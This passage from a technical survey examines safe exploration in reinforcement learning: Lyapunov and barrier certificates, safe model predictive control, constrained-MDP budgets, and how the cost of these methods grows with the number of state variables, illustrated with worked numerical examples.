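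Suppose $L_v = 2$, $L_f = 1.1$ and $L_\pi = 3$. The bracket is then 10.8, so a grid with $\tau = 0.01$ requires the Lyapunov function to fall by more than 0.108. At one grid point its current value is 0.50, its predicted next value is 0.35, and the uncertainty adds 0.04 to that prediction. The guaranteed fall is 0.11, which just passes. With $\tau = 0.02$ the required fall doubles to 0.216, and the same point would fail even though the pendulum is unchanged.

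No grid point very close to the target can pass, because a value of 0.05 cannot fall by 0.108. In that area the algorithm relies on the safe seed, a small region in which the initial policy is known to stabilize the system.

The algorithm then looks for the largest level $m$ at which every grid point in $V(m)$ passes, so a single failure can limit the certified set. If the lowest-valued point that fails has a value of 0.8, the certified set stops below 0.8, even if thousands of points with higher values would pass.

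To improve the model, the algorithm takes a measurement inside this set. The action it tries there may raise the value and push the pendulum away from upright, as long as the worst-case next state is still in the certified set, that is, $u_n(s,a) \leq m$. The current policy can then bring the pendulum back. Among the state-action pairs that meet this condition, the algorithm picks the one with the widest interval, much as SafeOpt does.

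The policy is a neural network, which the algorithm updates by gradient descent to minimize the sum over grid points of the immediate cost, the predicted future cost, and a penalty for falling short of the required decrease. The penalty alone does not guarantee safety, because an update may lower the cost by violating the decrease requirement. To ensure safety, the algorithm then computes a new certified set for the new policy. If the set has shrunk, it can go back to the old policy. The update also discourages policies whose actions change sharply with the state, because a larger $L_\pi$ raises the margin everywhere.

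### The pendulum experiment and the theorem behind it

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated inverted pendulum with two state variables, angle and angular velocity. The motor was too weak to bring the pendulum back upright once it tilted past a certain angle. The prior model assumed too low a mass and no friction, so the initial policy pushed too weakly and was safe only in a small region. The new policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each.

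After 50 measurements, the certified region was much larger and still lay inside the true one. The policy performed far better than the initial one, and the pendulum never fell during learning. This was an early demonstration that a neural-network policy can improve inside a certified region, but the pendulum is about the smallest system with interesting dynamics. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that the grid becomes unmanageable as the number of state variables grows.

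The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the certified set always lies inside the true region of attraction and no chosen measurement takes the system out of it. It also states that exploration is complete in the same limited sense as SafeMDP's, for the given Lyapunov function. The two statements together need the following:

- The engineer supplies an initial policy that stabilizes the system in some small region.
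- The engineer supplies a Lyapunov function. A badly shaped one can leave most of the true safe region uncertified, however much data the algorithm collects.
- The algorithm knows Lipschitz constants for the dynamics, the policies and the Lyapunov function.
- It also knows an upper bound on the RKHS norm of the model error, which is as hard to obtain here as it is for SafeOpt.
- The agent observes the full state, the true dynamics are deterministic, and the measurement noise is well behaved.
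- The agent can start each measurement from whichever state in the certified set it chooses.

In practice the last condition means a reset before every measurement, as *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* points out. An experimenter can start a simulated pendulum at 12 degrees with a chosen speed, but it's harder to start a drone in mid-air with a chosen tilt and spin. Without resets the agent is still safe, because it stays in the certified set, but it may never reach the states it most needs to measure.

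The pendulum experiment, like the Mars rover one, used a fixed multiplier (here 2) instead of the one the theorem requires. The fixed multiplier gives high confidence only at each state separately, but the certificate needs the confidence bounds to hold at every grid point in the level set at once. The pendulum's lack of failures is therefore evidence for the method, but the theorem does not cover it.

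### Barriers for systems that never settle

A car driving laps never settles at a target state, so a Lyapunov function for a resting point is the wrong certificate for it. A barrier function only has to separate where the system starts from where it must not go. Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a version for systems with random outcomes. Their barrier $B$ is never negative and satisfies three conditions:

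$$B(s_0) \leq \eta, \qquad B(s) \geq \nu \ \text{ in every unsafe state}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[B(s') \mid s] - B(s) \leq \kappa \ \text{ in every state}$$

The barrier may therefore rise, by up to $\kappa$ per step on average. Over $T$ steps, the chance of ever entering an unsafe state is at most

$$\frac{\eta + \kappa T}{\nu}$$

To see why, suppose the run stops as soon as it enters an unsafe state. If this happens with probability $p$, the expected value of $B$ at the end is at least $p\nu$. Since $B$ starts at no more than $\eta$ and rises by at most $\kappa$ per step on average, its expected value after $T$ steps is at most $\eta + \kappa T$, so $p$ is at most $(\eta + \kappa T)/\nu$. With $\eta = 0.01$, $\nu = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.0001$, this bound is 3 percent for 200 steps and 11 percent for 1,000 steps. If $\kappa$ is ten times as large, the bound for 1,000 steps exceeds 1 and gives no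 information, so the bound is useful for long runs only when $\kappa$ is very small.

The conditions on a Lyapunov or barrier function apply to every state, so fitting a function that is low in the safe states an agent has visited and high in the unsafe ones does not prove safety. An unvisited state between two visited ones may lead directly to an unsafe state. When outcomes are random, the agent can't be certain that the conditions hold even at the states it has visited, because they concern an average over outcomes and each observed transition is a single sample. If one transition in fifty from some state ends in failure, ten observations from that state will show no failure 82 percent of the time.

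For deterministic systems, *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) handles uncertainty about the dynamics much as Berkenkamp and colleagues do. It uses a model that predicts a set of possible next states, and it requires every state in that set to be on the safe side of the barrier.

Majumdar and colleagues estimate the average directly from data. They represent $B$ as a sum of kernel bumps and predict its expected next value as a weighted sum of its values at the next states observed so far:

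$$\mathbb{E}[B(s') \mid s,a] \;\approx\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i(s,a)\, B(s_i')$$

The weights depend on how similar $(s,a)$ is to each recorded state and action. This technique, a conditional mean embedding, needs no explicit model of the dynamics. To allow for error in the estimate, the method adds a margin of $\epsilon \bar B$, where $\bar B$ is an upper bound on the norm of the barrier and $\epsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. If every state has an action that keeps the estimated rise plus this margin below $\kappa$, a policy that picks such actions satisfies the third condition with high confidence. The proof assumes that the true dynamics are regular enough for the chosen kernel.

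The agent learns its policy and the barrier at the same time. When it is in an unsafe state, it fits a linear model to the last 500 transitions and replaces its next action with the closest one that the model predicts will lead back to low values of $B$. The published algorithm makes this correction only once the state is already unsafe, so the barrier does more to shorten violations than to prevent them.

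They tested the method on seven simulated systems:

| System | State variables | Training steps | Violations in training | Reported safety probability of the final policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2 | 50,000 | 342 | 0.572 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 50,000 | 4,211 | 0.643 |
| Inverted pendulum | 4 | 200,000 | 24 | 0.972 |
| Hopper | 11 | 600,000 | 5,250 | 0.958 |
| Walker | 17 | 600,000 | 7,289 | 0.915 |
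| Ant | 27 | 600,000 | 105,113 | 0.729 |
| Humanoid | 376 | 1,000,000 | 923 | 0.872 |

The final policies had no violations in testing on the five systems with four or more state variables. On the ant, the policy earned a reward of 5,820, while the best of four agents trained with adjustable cost penalties earned 1,404 and violated the constraint. On the two smallest systems, the method was no better than those agents, and on the mountain car it violated the constraint more often than any of them.

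The ant was much less safe during training, when it violated its constraint about once every six steps. Majumdar and colleagues allow some violations by design, and by "safe exploration" they mean satisfying the conditions on the barrier. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and their colleagues mean something different by safety during learning.

There is also a problem with the reported probabilities. The theorem requires $\kappa$ to be large enough for the worst state, but the published formula takes the minimum over states, which covers only the most favourable one. A rough calculation suggests that the effect is large. In a state far from all the data, both $B$ and its predicted next value are close to zero, so $\kappa$ must be at least the margin $\epsilon \bar B$. With 2,000 samples and the settings in the paper, $\epsilon$ is about 0.093, and $\bar B$ is at least as large as $\nu$. Over 1,000 steps,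 the bound on the probability of failure is then at least 93. Bringing this part of the bound below 1 would take about 17 million samples. If the experiments used the formula as published, the values in the last column of the table are not proven lower bounds.

A more direct way to handle the gaps between samples is to impose the conditions at every state while searching for the barrier. The resulting optimization problem has infinitely many constraints and is usually intractable. Schön, Zhong and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Learning of Safety Barriers*, write the barrier as a finite sum of waves, which lets them replace the problem with an ordinary linear program. They demonstrated this in two case studies, one of which used a system with a neural-network controller. Their method verifies a given system and does not determine what to explore.

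### Learning in one continuous run

The theorem of Berkenkamp and colleagues assumes that the system can be reset, which is a serious obstacle for a drone or a car. An alternative is to let the agent leave its safe set, as long as it always has a plan for getting back.

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) built a controller of this kind in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*. It used model predictive control, which plans a limited number of steps ahead, carries out the start of the plan and then plans again. Every plan had to end in a known safe set. They tested the controller on a simulated pendulum and a cart balancing a pole. The guarantee covered safety but not how much the agent would learn.

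Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, supply the missing part. The agent knows which states are forbidden but not the dynamics. From its measurements, Gaussian processes define a set of plausible dynamics that contains the true one with high probability. The agent then looks for a plan that meets two requirements:

- Under all plausible dynamics and all possible noise, the plan avoids forbidden states and ends in the safe set.
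- Under at least one of the plausible dynamics, the plan passes through a state where the model is still very uncertain.

Because the agent doesn't know the true dynamics, it may miss the uncertain state it was aiming for. Prajapat and colleagues prove that it learns something anyway. Suppose the model's one-step predictions along the actual path were all accurate to within 0.01, there is no noise, and the dynamics can enlarge a deviation by at most 10 percent per step. After ten steps the agent can be at most

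$$0.01 \times (1 + 1.1 + 1.1^2 + \dots + 1.1^9) \approx 0.16$$

away from where it expected to be. If it ends up further away, at least one prediction was off by more than 0.01, and the agent has just taken a measurement there. If it stays closer, it passes near the uncertain state and measures that region instead.

The agent rarely has to go all the way back. After an informative measurement, it updates the model and replans from where it is. It can always fall back on the rest of the old plan, because new data only remove candidates from the set of plausible dynamics, and a plan that was safe under all of them is still safe under those that remain. Because planning starts from the agent's current state, the algorithm needs no grid over the whole state space.

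A version called SageDynX learns only as much as its task requires. It stops exploring when the reward it can already guarantee is close to the highest reward that any plausible dynamics would allow. Prajapat and colleagues prove that it stops after finitely many rounds, stays safe throughout with high probability, and ends with a policy that is nearly optimal among those it can reach by gradual, safe changes.

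The tests of SageDynX used a simulated drone with six state variables and a simulated racing car with four, with ten random seeds for each. The drone had to follow a heart-shaped path despite unknown aerodynamic forces. In both tasks, SageDynX's cumulative shortfall relative to a controller that knew the true dynamics was about a tenth that of a controller that didn't learn, or of one that explored first and optimized afterwards. Planning took about 32 milliseconds per control sequence for the car, which is fast enough for real-time use. To plan this quickly, SageDynX considers only simple policies and checks a finite sample of plausible dynamics, from which it constructs an outer bound on where the system could go.

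The method no longer needs resets, but its requirements for the safe set are stricter. A known policy must keep the system inside the set under all plausible dynamics, and the agent must be able to steer between any two states in the set, in either direction, without leaving it. SageDynX also requires fairly accurate knowledge of the dynamics inside the set. Prajapat and colleagues suggest constructing the set from a single Lyapunov function that works for many sampled dynamics, so the engineer still has to find such a function, though only for a small region. The method also needs known RKHS norm bounds and a hard limit on the noise.

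Long plans are also a weakness. With the same 10 percent growth per step, an error of 0.01 at each step can accumulate to a deviation of about 12 after 50 steps. Prajapat and colleagues note that their bounds grow exponentially with the length of the plan when the dynamics can amplify deviations. This is less of a problem for systems that damp disturbances on their own or under a good controller.

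### A cost budget that is also called a Lyapunov function

*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "Lyapunov function" in a different sense. In its constrained MDP setting, the Lyapunov function $L(s)$ is an upper bound on the expected future cost from state $s$, which does not establish that a physical system will settle down.

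It helps to think of $L(s)$ as a budget. The budget at the start is at most the cost limit $d$, it is zero at the end of the episode, and in every state the policy must satisfy

$$c(s) + \mathbb{E}_\pi[L(s')] \leq L(s)$$

The budget at each state must be at least the immediate cost plus the expected budget at the next state. Applying this condition at every step shows that the expected total cost is at most $L(s_0)$, which is at most $d$. The agent can therefore keep to the limit for the whole episode by checking this condition one state at a time.

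The budget comes from a baseline policy that already meets the limit. Suppose the limit is 5, the baseline has an expected cost of 2, and its episodes last 60 steps on average. The unused 3 units allow an extra 0.05 per step, so the budget $L(s)$ is the baseline's expected remaining cost plus 0.05 for each expected remaining step. In a state with a budget of 1 and no immediate cost, suppose a detour leads to an expected budget of 0.9 and a shortcut to 1.3. The agent may take the shortcut at most a quarter of the time, since $0.25 \times 1.3 + 0.75 \times 0.9 = 1$.

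The algorithm finds the best policy that satisfies the condition, makes it the new baseline, computes a new budget, and repeats. Chow and colleagues prove that if the first policy meets the cost limit, so does every later one, and that performance never gets worse. The proof assumes that the algorithm is given the transition probabilities and can calculate exact values for every state.

For larger problems, neural networks estimate the expected cost and the remaining time, and another network is trained to imitate the policy that the condition allows. The guarantee then holds only if the networks "have low errors", and small errors can add up. If the condition fails by 0.05 at every step of a 200-step episode, the expected cost can exceed the limit by 10, so with a limit of 5 it could reach 15. The proof that every intermediate policy is safe therefore doesn't apply to the network version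 without a bound on these errors, which nobody has before training.

The method still worked well in Chow and colleagues' experiments on a 25-by-25 grid with obstacles, where the agents saw either their position or an image of the map. Once an agent had found a policy within the limit, its later policies stayed within it, while agents trained with a cost penalty were more likely to break the limit during training. But the learning agents started from a randomized policy, not the safe baseline the proof requires, so these results don't cover the period before an agent found its first safe policy.

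The 2018 algorithms also choose among a limited number of actions, and *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) extends the approach to continuous actions. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes two ways to do this. One adjusts the policy network's parameters after each update until the policy satisfies the condition, and the other corrects each action separately. Both still depend on a learned estimate of the budget, so an error in that estimate can allow an unsafe action.

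## What grows with the number of state variables

The safety proofs hold for any number of state variables. SafeMDP is as safe with the 17 variables of a simulated walking robot as with the two of the Mars map, if its constants are right. But with 17 variables it may need so many cells, measurements or computing steps that it never gets far from its starting region.

Below, $d$ is the number of variables an algorithm searches over. For a rover these are state variables, and for SafeOpt they are the settings of a controller.

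### Covering the space

A grid with ten cells per axis has $10^d$ cells for $d$ state variables. Two variables give 100 cells, and twelve, the number of joint controls on the Doggo robot, give $10^{12}$. A computer that checks a million cells per second would finish the two-variable grid in a ten-thousandth of a second and the twelve-variable grid in 11.6 days. With 17 variables it would need about 3,000 years.

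With ten points per axis, the grid also becomes coarser as axes are added, because the corners of each cell are further from its centre. In a cube with sides of length 1, the largest distance from any point to the nearest grid point is $0.05\sqrt{d}$, or 0.07 for two variables and 0.17 for twelve. The Lyapunov check requires a larger decrease as this distance grows. Keeping the distance at 0.07 with twelve variables requires about 25 points per axis, or roughly $5 \times 10^{16}$ cells.

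SafeOpt needs extra computation because it finds expanders by comparing certified cells with uncertified ones. With $n$ cells there can be up to $n^2/4$ such pairs, which is 250,000 for three variables and 250 billion for six. Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces*, consider SafeOpt hard to apply with more than three variables for this kind of reason.

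A faster computer would help with grids, but not with the number of measurements. Under the Lipschitz rule, a measurement with lower bound $l$ certifies every point within a distance $r = (l-h)/L$. These points form a ball, whose volume in $d$ dimensions is

$$V_d(r) = \frac{\pi^{d/2}}{\Gamma(d/2+1)}\, r^d$$

where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions, so that $\Gamma(n+1) = n!$ for whole numbers. For $r = 0.1$ the volume is 0.0314 with two variables and $2.55 \times 10^{-10}$ with ten. Covering a cube of volume 1 takes at least $1/V_d(r)$ balls:

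| Variables | Grid cells, ten points per axis | Balls of radius 0.1, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 32 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 239 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 2,027 |
| 6 | 1 million | 194,000 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 3.9 billion |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 750 billion |

The true numbers are higher because balls cannot cover a cube without overlapping. At one measurement per second, 3.9 billion measurements take 124 years. Covering the ten-dimensional cube with 32 balls would require a radius of at least 0.64 for each ball, so the safety margin would have to be more than six times as large.

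The table's fixed radius of 0.1 is also optimistic. If safety can change equally fast along every axis, the Lipschitz constant grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. Going from two variables to ten then shrinks the radius from 0.1 to 0.045, which raises the minimum for ten variables from 3.9 billion to about 12 trillion.

These figures are for certifying the whole cube, which an agent may not need to do. The diagonal of the ten-dimensional cube is 3.16 long, so an agent that moves 0.1 at a time can cross it in 32 steps if the path is safe and the agent knows which direction to go. Most attempts to handle more variables exploit the fact that crossing a space takes far fewer steps than covering it.

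### Information gain

A Gaussian process can do better than separate balls, because the values of a smooth function at different points constrain each other. How much better depends on the information gain $\gamma_t$, which in turn depends on the kernel. The squared-exponential kernel describes extremely smooth functions. The Matérn kernels have a smoothness parameter $\nu$, and a lower $\nu$ allows rougher functions. Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020), in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*, give these upper bounds:

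$$\gamma_t = O\big((\log t)^{d+1}\big) \ \text{ (squared-exponential)}, \qquad \gamma_t = \tilde O\big(t^{\frac{d}{2\nu+d}}\big) \ \text{ (Matérn)}$$

The tilde means that the formula leaves out logarithmic factors.

SafeMDP finishes exploring once $t/(\beta_t\gamma_t)$ exceeds a fixed number that depends on the accuracy $\epsilon$ and the number of reachable states. Its multiplier $\beta_t$ itself contains $300\,\gamma_t\ln^3(t/\delta)$, so the information gain enters twice. With the Matérn bound, and again without logarithms, the ratio grows as

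$$\frac{t}{\gamma_t^2} \;\sim\; t^{\,1-\frac{2d}{2\nu+d}} \;=\; t^{\frac{2\nu-d}{2\nu+d}}$$

The exponent is positive only if $d < 2\nu$. If it is zero or negative, the ratio never reaches the required number, however long the agent explores, and the theorem no longer promises that exploration will finish. Turchetta and colleagues used a Matérn kernel with $\nu = 5/2$ for the Martian heights, which allows at most four variables. Halving $\epsilon$ makes the required number four times as large, and the effect on the number of measurements depends heavily on $d$:

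| Variables | Exponent of $t$ for $\nu = 5/2$ | Measurements needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 8 times as many |
| 2 | 3/7 | 25 times as many |
| 3 | 1/4 | 256 times as many |
| 4 | 1/9 | 262,144 times as many |
| 5 | 0 | No finite number from this bound |

When SafeMDP appeared in 2016, the available bound was weaker. It had $d(d+1)$ where the newer bound has $d$, according to *On Lower Bounds for Standard and Robust Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020), so the condition was $d(d+1) < 2\nu$. For $\nu = 5/2$, this holds only for $d = 1$, so it fails for the map of Mars, which has two variables.

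With the squared-exponential kernel, the exploration time is finite for every $d$, but it can still be impractically long. The ratio is $t/(\log t)^{2d+5}$. If all constants are 1, $t$ overtakes $(\log t)^{2d+5}$ at about $10^{13}$ measurements for two variables and $10^{52}$ for ten.

The condition $d < 2\nu$ is probably more a weakness of the proof than a fact about exploration. It arises because the information gain enters twice. The best algorithms for optimization without safety constraints avoid this. *Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization* (2025) bounds their regret, the total shortfall from always choosing the best setting, by about $\sqrt{t\,\gamma_t}$. The average shortfall per trial then shrinks for every $d$, though slowly. For $\nu = 5/2$, halving it takes 7 times as many trials with two variables, 64 times as many with ten and about 1,000 times as many with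 twenty. Vakili and colleagues show that this rate matches a known lower bound up to logarithmic factors, so no algorithm can improve on it much without further assumptions about the function.

A larger information gain also widens the confidence intervals. In the bound that Fiedler and colleagues use, the multiplier is the norm plus roughly $\sqrt{2\gamma_t + 2\ln(1/\delta)}$. If the information gain $\gamma_t$ equals the Matérn rate exactly, then after 525 measurements $\gamma_t$ is 6 with two variables and 65 with ten, and for $\delta = 0.05$ the square root rises from 4.2 to 11.7. The algorithm stays safe, but it needs much more precise predictions before it can certify anything new.

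### Why a finite number of states only partly helps

SafeMDP assumes finitely many states, which keeps its exploration time finite even when $d \geq 2\nu$. If each state has its own feature, any function on the states is a weighted sum of $|S|$ features, where $|S|$ is the number of states. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009) bounds the information gain for a weighted sum of $n$ features by $O(n\log t)$, so on a finite set the gain is at most of order $|S|\log t$, whatever the kernel. Once every state has been measured enough times, further measurements add little information.

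Putting this into SafeMDP's time bound gives

$$\frac{t}{|S|^2} \gtrsim \frac{|S|}{\epsilon^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t \gtrsim \frac{|S|^3}{\epsilon^2}$$

up to constants and logarithms. For the rover's 8,400 squares, $|S|^3$ is about $6 \times 10^{11}$, while the rover explored most of its reachable area with 525 measurements. The bound is plainly not a forecast. But with ten points per axis each further variable multiplies it by a thousand, so it is finite and still exponential in $d$.

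Tabular methods store a separate entry for each state and usually don't assume that similar states behave alike. They avoid the smoothness constants, but what the agent learns in one state doesn't help it in others. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, October 2026) presents a tabular method for tasks with several competing rewards. The method doesn't need to know the transition probabilities or costs in advance, and it has a proof of zero constraint violation throughout learning.

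Like *DOPE*, it requires a safe policy whose cost is known and strictly below the limit. In each episode, the agent computes a promising candidate policy and the highest cost that candidate could have given the data so far. Suppose the limit is 2, the safe policy costs 1 and the candidate could cost up to 6. The agent then runs the candidate with probability 0.2 and the safe policy otherwise, so the expected cost is at most $0.2 \times 6 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$.

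"Zero violation" therefore means that the expected cost, averaged over this random choice, stays within the limit. In episodes where the agent runs the candidate, the expected cost may be well above the limit. The first candidate picks its actions at random. If an episode has ten steps and can cost up to 10, the agent runs this candidate in its first episode with probability 1/9.

For $T$ episodes of $H$ steps with $|A|$ actions, the main term in the bound on how far the final policy falls short of the best safe one is

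$$\left(\frac{H}{m}\right)^2 H^3\, |S|^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{|A|}{T}}$$

where $m$ is the margin between the limit and the safe policy's cost. (This is for a limit on the total cost of an episode.) Keeping the shortfall constant takes a number of episodes proportional to $|S|^3$, so doubling the number of states requires eight times as many. Li and colleagues also have a version that explores once and can then serve any weighting of the rewards, and its number of episodes grows as $|S|^4$.

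With 100 states, four actions, ten steps, a margin of 1 and a tolerated shortfall of 1, the formula gives $4 \times 10^{16}$ episodes if the hidden factors are treated as 1. With 1,000 states, it gives $4 \times 10^{19}$. Such upper bounds are usually very loose, and the algorithm may well learn much faster, in which case the proof doesn't provide a realistic estimate of the learning time.

A simpler counting argument gives a bound that grows more slowly with the number of states. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, assume known transitions and a known Lipschitz constant, and bound exploration by $D\,|S|\,N$ steps, where $N$ is the number of measurements needed to estimate one state's value accurately enough and $D$ is the longest trip between two certified states. Apart from $D$, the bound is linear in $|S|$, but $|S|$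 still grows as $10^d$.

Accounting for many states in the failure probability is a much smaller problem. The confidence intervals of Murali and colleagues have to hold in every state at once, but $|S|$ appears only inside a logarithm. With ten nearby measurements and $\delta = 0.05$, going from 400 states to $10^{12}$ makes the noise part of the interval only 1.7 times as wide.

### When states are images or text

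The smoothness assumption requires a way to measure distance between states. Turchetta and colleagues assume that the safety function is Lipschitz continuous "with respect to some metric". On a map, the obvious metric is distance in metres, but there is no equally obvious choice when the state is a camera image.

A state made up of three greyscale frames of 64 by 64 pixels, enough to show how things are moving, contains 12,288 numbers between 0 and 1. One could measure the distance between two such states as the Euclidean distance between points in a 12,288-dimensional space. If a small obstacle appears on the road ahead and turns a patch of 2 by 2 pixels from white to black in all three frames, twelve numbers change by 1, so the distance is $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.5$. If the sun comes out instead and every pixel gets brighter by 0.05, the distance is $0.05\sqrt{12{,}288} \approx 5.5$, so this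 harmless change counts as larger than the appearance of the obstacle.

If the obstacle's appearance changes the image by a distance of 3.5 and lowers the safety value from 0.5 to −0.5, a valid Lipschitz constant $L$ must be at least $1/3.5 \approx 0.29$. With a threshold of 0, the agent can then use a state with a value of 0.5 to certify only images within a distance of 1.7. That includes a uniform change in brightness of up to 1.6 percent, but not one of 5 percent. The guarantee remains valid, but the agent cannot recognize that the same road is safe on a sunnier day.

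High dimension also makes most distances similar. Two random points in a square of side 1 are about 0.5 apart, with a standard deviation of about 0.25. Two random images of 12,288 numbers, each between 0 and 1, are about 45 apart, and the standard deviation is still about 0.24, so even the nearest of a thousand random images is hardly nearer than the others. Real images are not random and vary in fewer ways, which is why learning from them is possible, but pixel distance does not separate those ways from the rest.

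The same problem is worse for text. "Delete the files after the backup" and "Delete the files before the backup" differ by one word, and a dose of 50 mg differs from 5 mg by one character, so any distance based on characters would need an enormous $L$ to be valid. Two harmless instructions with the same meaning may also have no words in common, which can place them far apart under such a distance.

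The natural remedy is to train a network that turns each state $s$ into a shorter list of numbers $z(s)$, and to measure distances between those lists. The proofs would then need

$$|f(s) - f(s')| \leq L\,\|z(s) - z(s')\|$$

for all pairs of states, with a known $L$. In particular, the network must never give a safe state and an unsafe one the same representation. A network trained only to predict reward could easily do so. For a warehouse robot, a dry floor and an oily one may promise the same reward until it slips. SafeMDP also has to know where each action leads, so the representation must keep whatever determines the next state, or the return check will trace routes that don't exist.

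If safety were a weighted sum of $k$ learned features, the information gain would no longer grow exponentially. It would be at most of order $k\log t$, and doubling $k$ would roughly quadruple its contribution to SafeMDP's time bound. But someone has to establish the inequality above for states the agent has not visited, including unsafe ones. Training examples from inside the certified set cannot do this, for the same reason that they cannot provide a trustworthy norm. Examples of unsafe states would have to come from a simulator or from records of past accidents, and even then the inequality would be established only for those examples, not proved in general.

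### The safe seed and the shape of the safe region

A seed that covers a tenth of each variable's range fills 1 percent of the space when there are two variables, and a trillionth when there are twelve. To fill 1 percent of a twelve-dimensional space, a seed has to cover 68 percent of each range. So when an engineer knows that a controller is safe near its normal operating point, that knowledge covers a much smaller share of the state space in a system with more variables.

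This matters less than it might seem, because SafeMDP can start from a single seed state. The seed needs enough safety margin for the algorithm to certify a neighbour, and a safe region must connect it to useful states.

Whether safe regions stay connected depends on more than $d$. If safety means that each variable stays within the middle 90 percent of its range, the safe share of the state space falls from 81 percent with two variables to 28 percent with twelve, but the safe region is still a single block. Extra variables can also open new routes, as when a robot arm with more joints reaches around an obstacle that would stop a simpler arm. On a grid, a cell has $2d$ direct neighbours. If each is independently unsafe with probability 3/4, the chance that all of them are unsafe is 32 percent with two variables and 0.1 percent with twelve. Real hazards are not independent, so this example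 shows only that more variables do not necessarily mean more isolated regions.

A connected region may still be impossible to certify if the safety values in a narrow gap are too close to the threshold. The agent must also find the gap, and more variables mean more directions to search.

### The way back

The return check takes more computation with every added variable, at least for methods that list all states. SafeMDP searches backwards from the states it already treats as safe. On the Mars map, with four moves per square, one search covers up to 33,600 moves. On a twelve-dimensional grid, with a step up or down along each axis, it covers up to $2.4 \times 10^{13}$ moves. Return routes can also get longer, since the proof by Turchetta and colleagues allows a route to have as many steps as there are states.

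An agent with more state variables may be just as able to return to earlier states. A slow robot arm that has moved safely through the air can usually go back the way it came, whether it has two joints or seven. Methods that plan from the current state, like that of Prajapat and colleagues, also avoid searching through all states.

Extra variables can make return harder for a different reason. If a designer adds the rover's battery charge to its state, driving north and then south brings the rover back to the same place but not to the same state, because it has less charge. Without a way to recharge, no drive is strictly reversible. The designer then has to define home as a set of states, such as the starting square with at least 20 percent charge, and the agent has to check that it can reach that set. A more detailed description of the state will include more things that only run down or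 wear out.

### Attempts with more variables

Several groups have tried to get past the limit of about three variables. Besides the work of Kirschner, Fiedler, Murali and their colleagues, there is the CoLSafe algorithm of Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost*. The number of variables in each search is often smaller than the system suggests:

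| Work | What the algorithm searches over | Variables in the search |
|---|---|---|
| Kirschner and colleagues | Inputs of test functions; settings of an X-ray laser | 2, 6 and 10; 5 to 40 |
| Fiedler and colleagues | Inputs of test functions | 2, 6 and 10 |
| Baumann and colleagues | Controller settings for a seven-joint arm | 2 in simulation, 3 on the real arm |
| Murali and colleagues | Positions on a map | 2 |

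Only Murali and colleagues deal with states that an agent has to travel between.

Kirschner and colleagues search along a series of straight lines instead of searching the whole space at once. Their algorithm picks a line through the best setting so far, often in a random direction, runs SafeOpt along it, moves to the best point it finds and repeats. Searching a grid on a line takes little computation for any $d$, and every trial is as safe as SafeOpt's under the same assumptions, including a known norm bound.

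The method's speed depends on where the search starts. Near an optimum where the function curves equally in all directions, each random line closes on average $1/d$ of the remaining gap, so halving the gap takes about 7 lines with ten variables and 27 with forty. Far from an optimum, the general bound on the number of lines grows exponentially with the effective dimension, which is the number of directions in which the function varies. Under this bound, halving the error multiplies the number of lines by 23 for ten effective dimensions and by about 740,000 for forty. The method can also get stuck where SafeOpt would not, for example in a U-shaped safe region, where the straight line from one arm to the other passes through unsafe settings.

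In constrained tests on standard functions, the line searches found better settings than SafeOpt with two variables, and better settings than a heuristic extension of SafeOpt with six and ten. The group then tuned the Swiss Free Electron Laser, a large machine that makes short X-ray pulses. Within 600 steps, or about 15 minutes, the safe version reached a higher pulse energy than the previous expert setting without violating its constraint. That constraint was mainly a minimum pulse energy, because the monitors for lost electrons were unavailable. Too weak a pulse is presumably a nuisance to the beam's users, whereas electron losses are more serious. The figure of 40 parameters comes from a single run.

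Fiedler and colleagues search the full space without a grid. Under the safety rule of LoSBO, the certified set is a union of balls, at most one for each measurement and each starting point. Their algorithm, LoS-GP-UCB, uses a standard gradient-based search to find the most promising point in each ball, then tries the best of these points. The computation is manageable with ten variables, and LoSBO's safety proof applies without changes.

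One of their test functions, $\exp(-4\|x\|^2)$ in ten dimensions, shows how such a search can avoid covering the space. The run starts where the function equals 0.4, at a distance of 0.48 from the peak. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the noise bound 0.01. The function's steepest slope is about 1.72, so the agent can certify a ball of radius 0.11 as safe after its first measurement. If it moves straight towards the peak, the value rises and the radii of the next two balls grow to about 0.22 and 0.41. The third move can reach the peak, just as it could with two variables. Finding the right direction is the hard part, and Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that exploration, unlike computation, remains difficult in high dimensions.

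Each test consisted of 100 runs of 100 steps and compared the algorithm only with random search. The Lipschitz constant came from evaluating the test function on a fine grid, which is not possible with a real machine.

The computing time of a standard Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so CoLSafe, by Baumann and colleagues, instead estimates each value as a weighted average of nearby measurements. In a simulation with 410 trials, SafeOpt took about an hour to choose its last setting, while CoLSafe took 12.3 seconds. On the real arm, CoLSafe started from the manufacturer's controller as the safe seed and improved on it without any failures.

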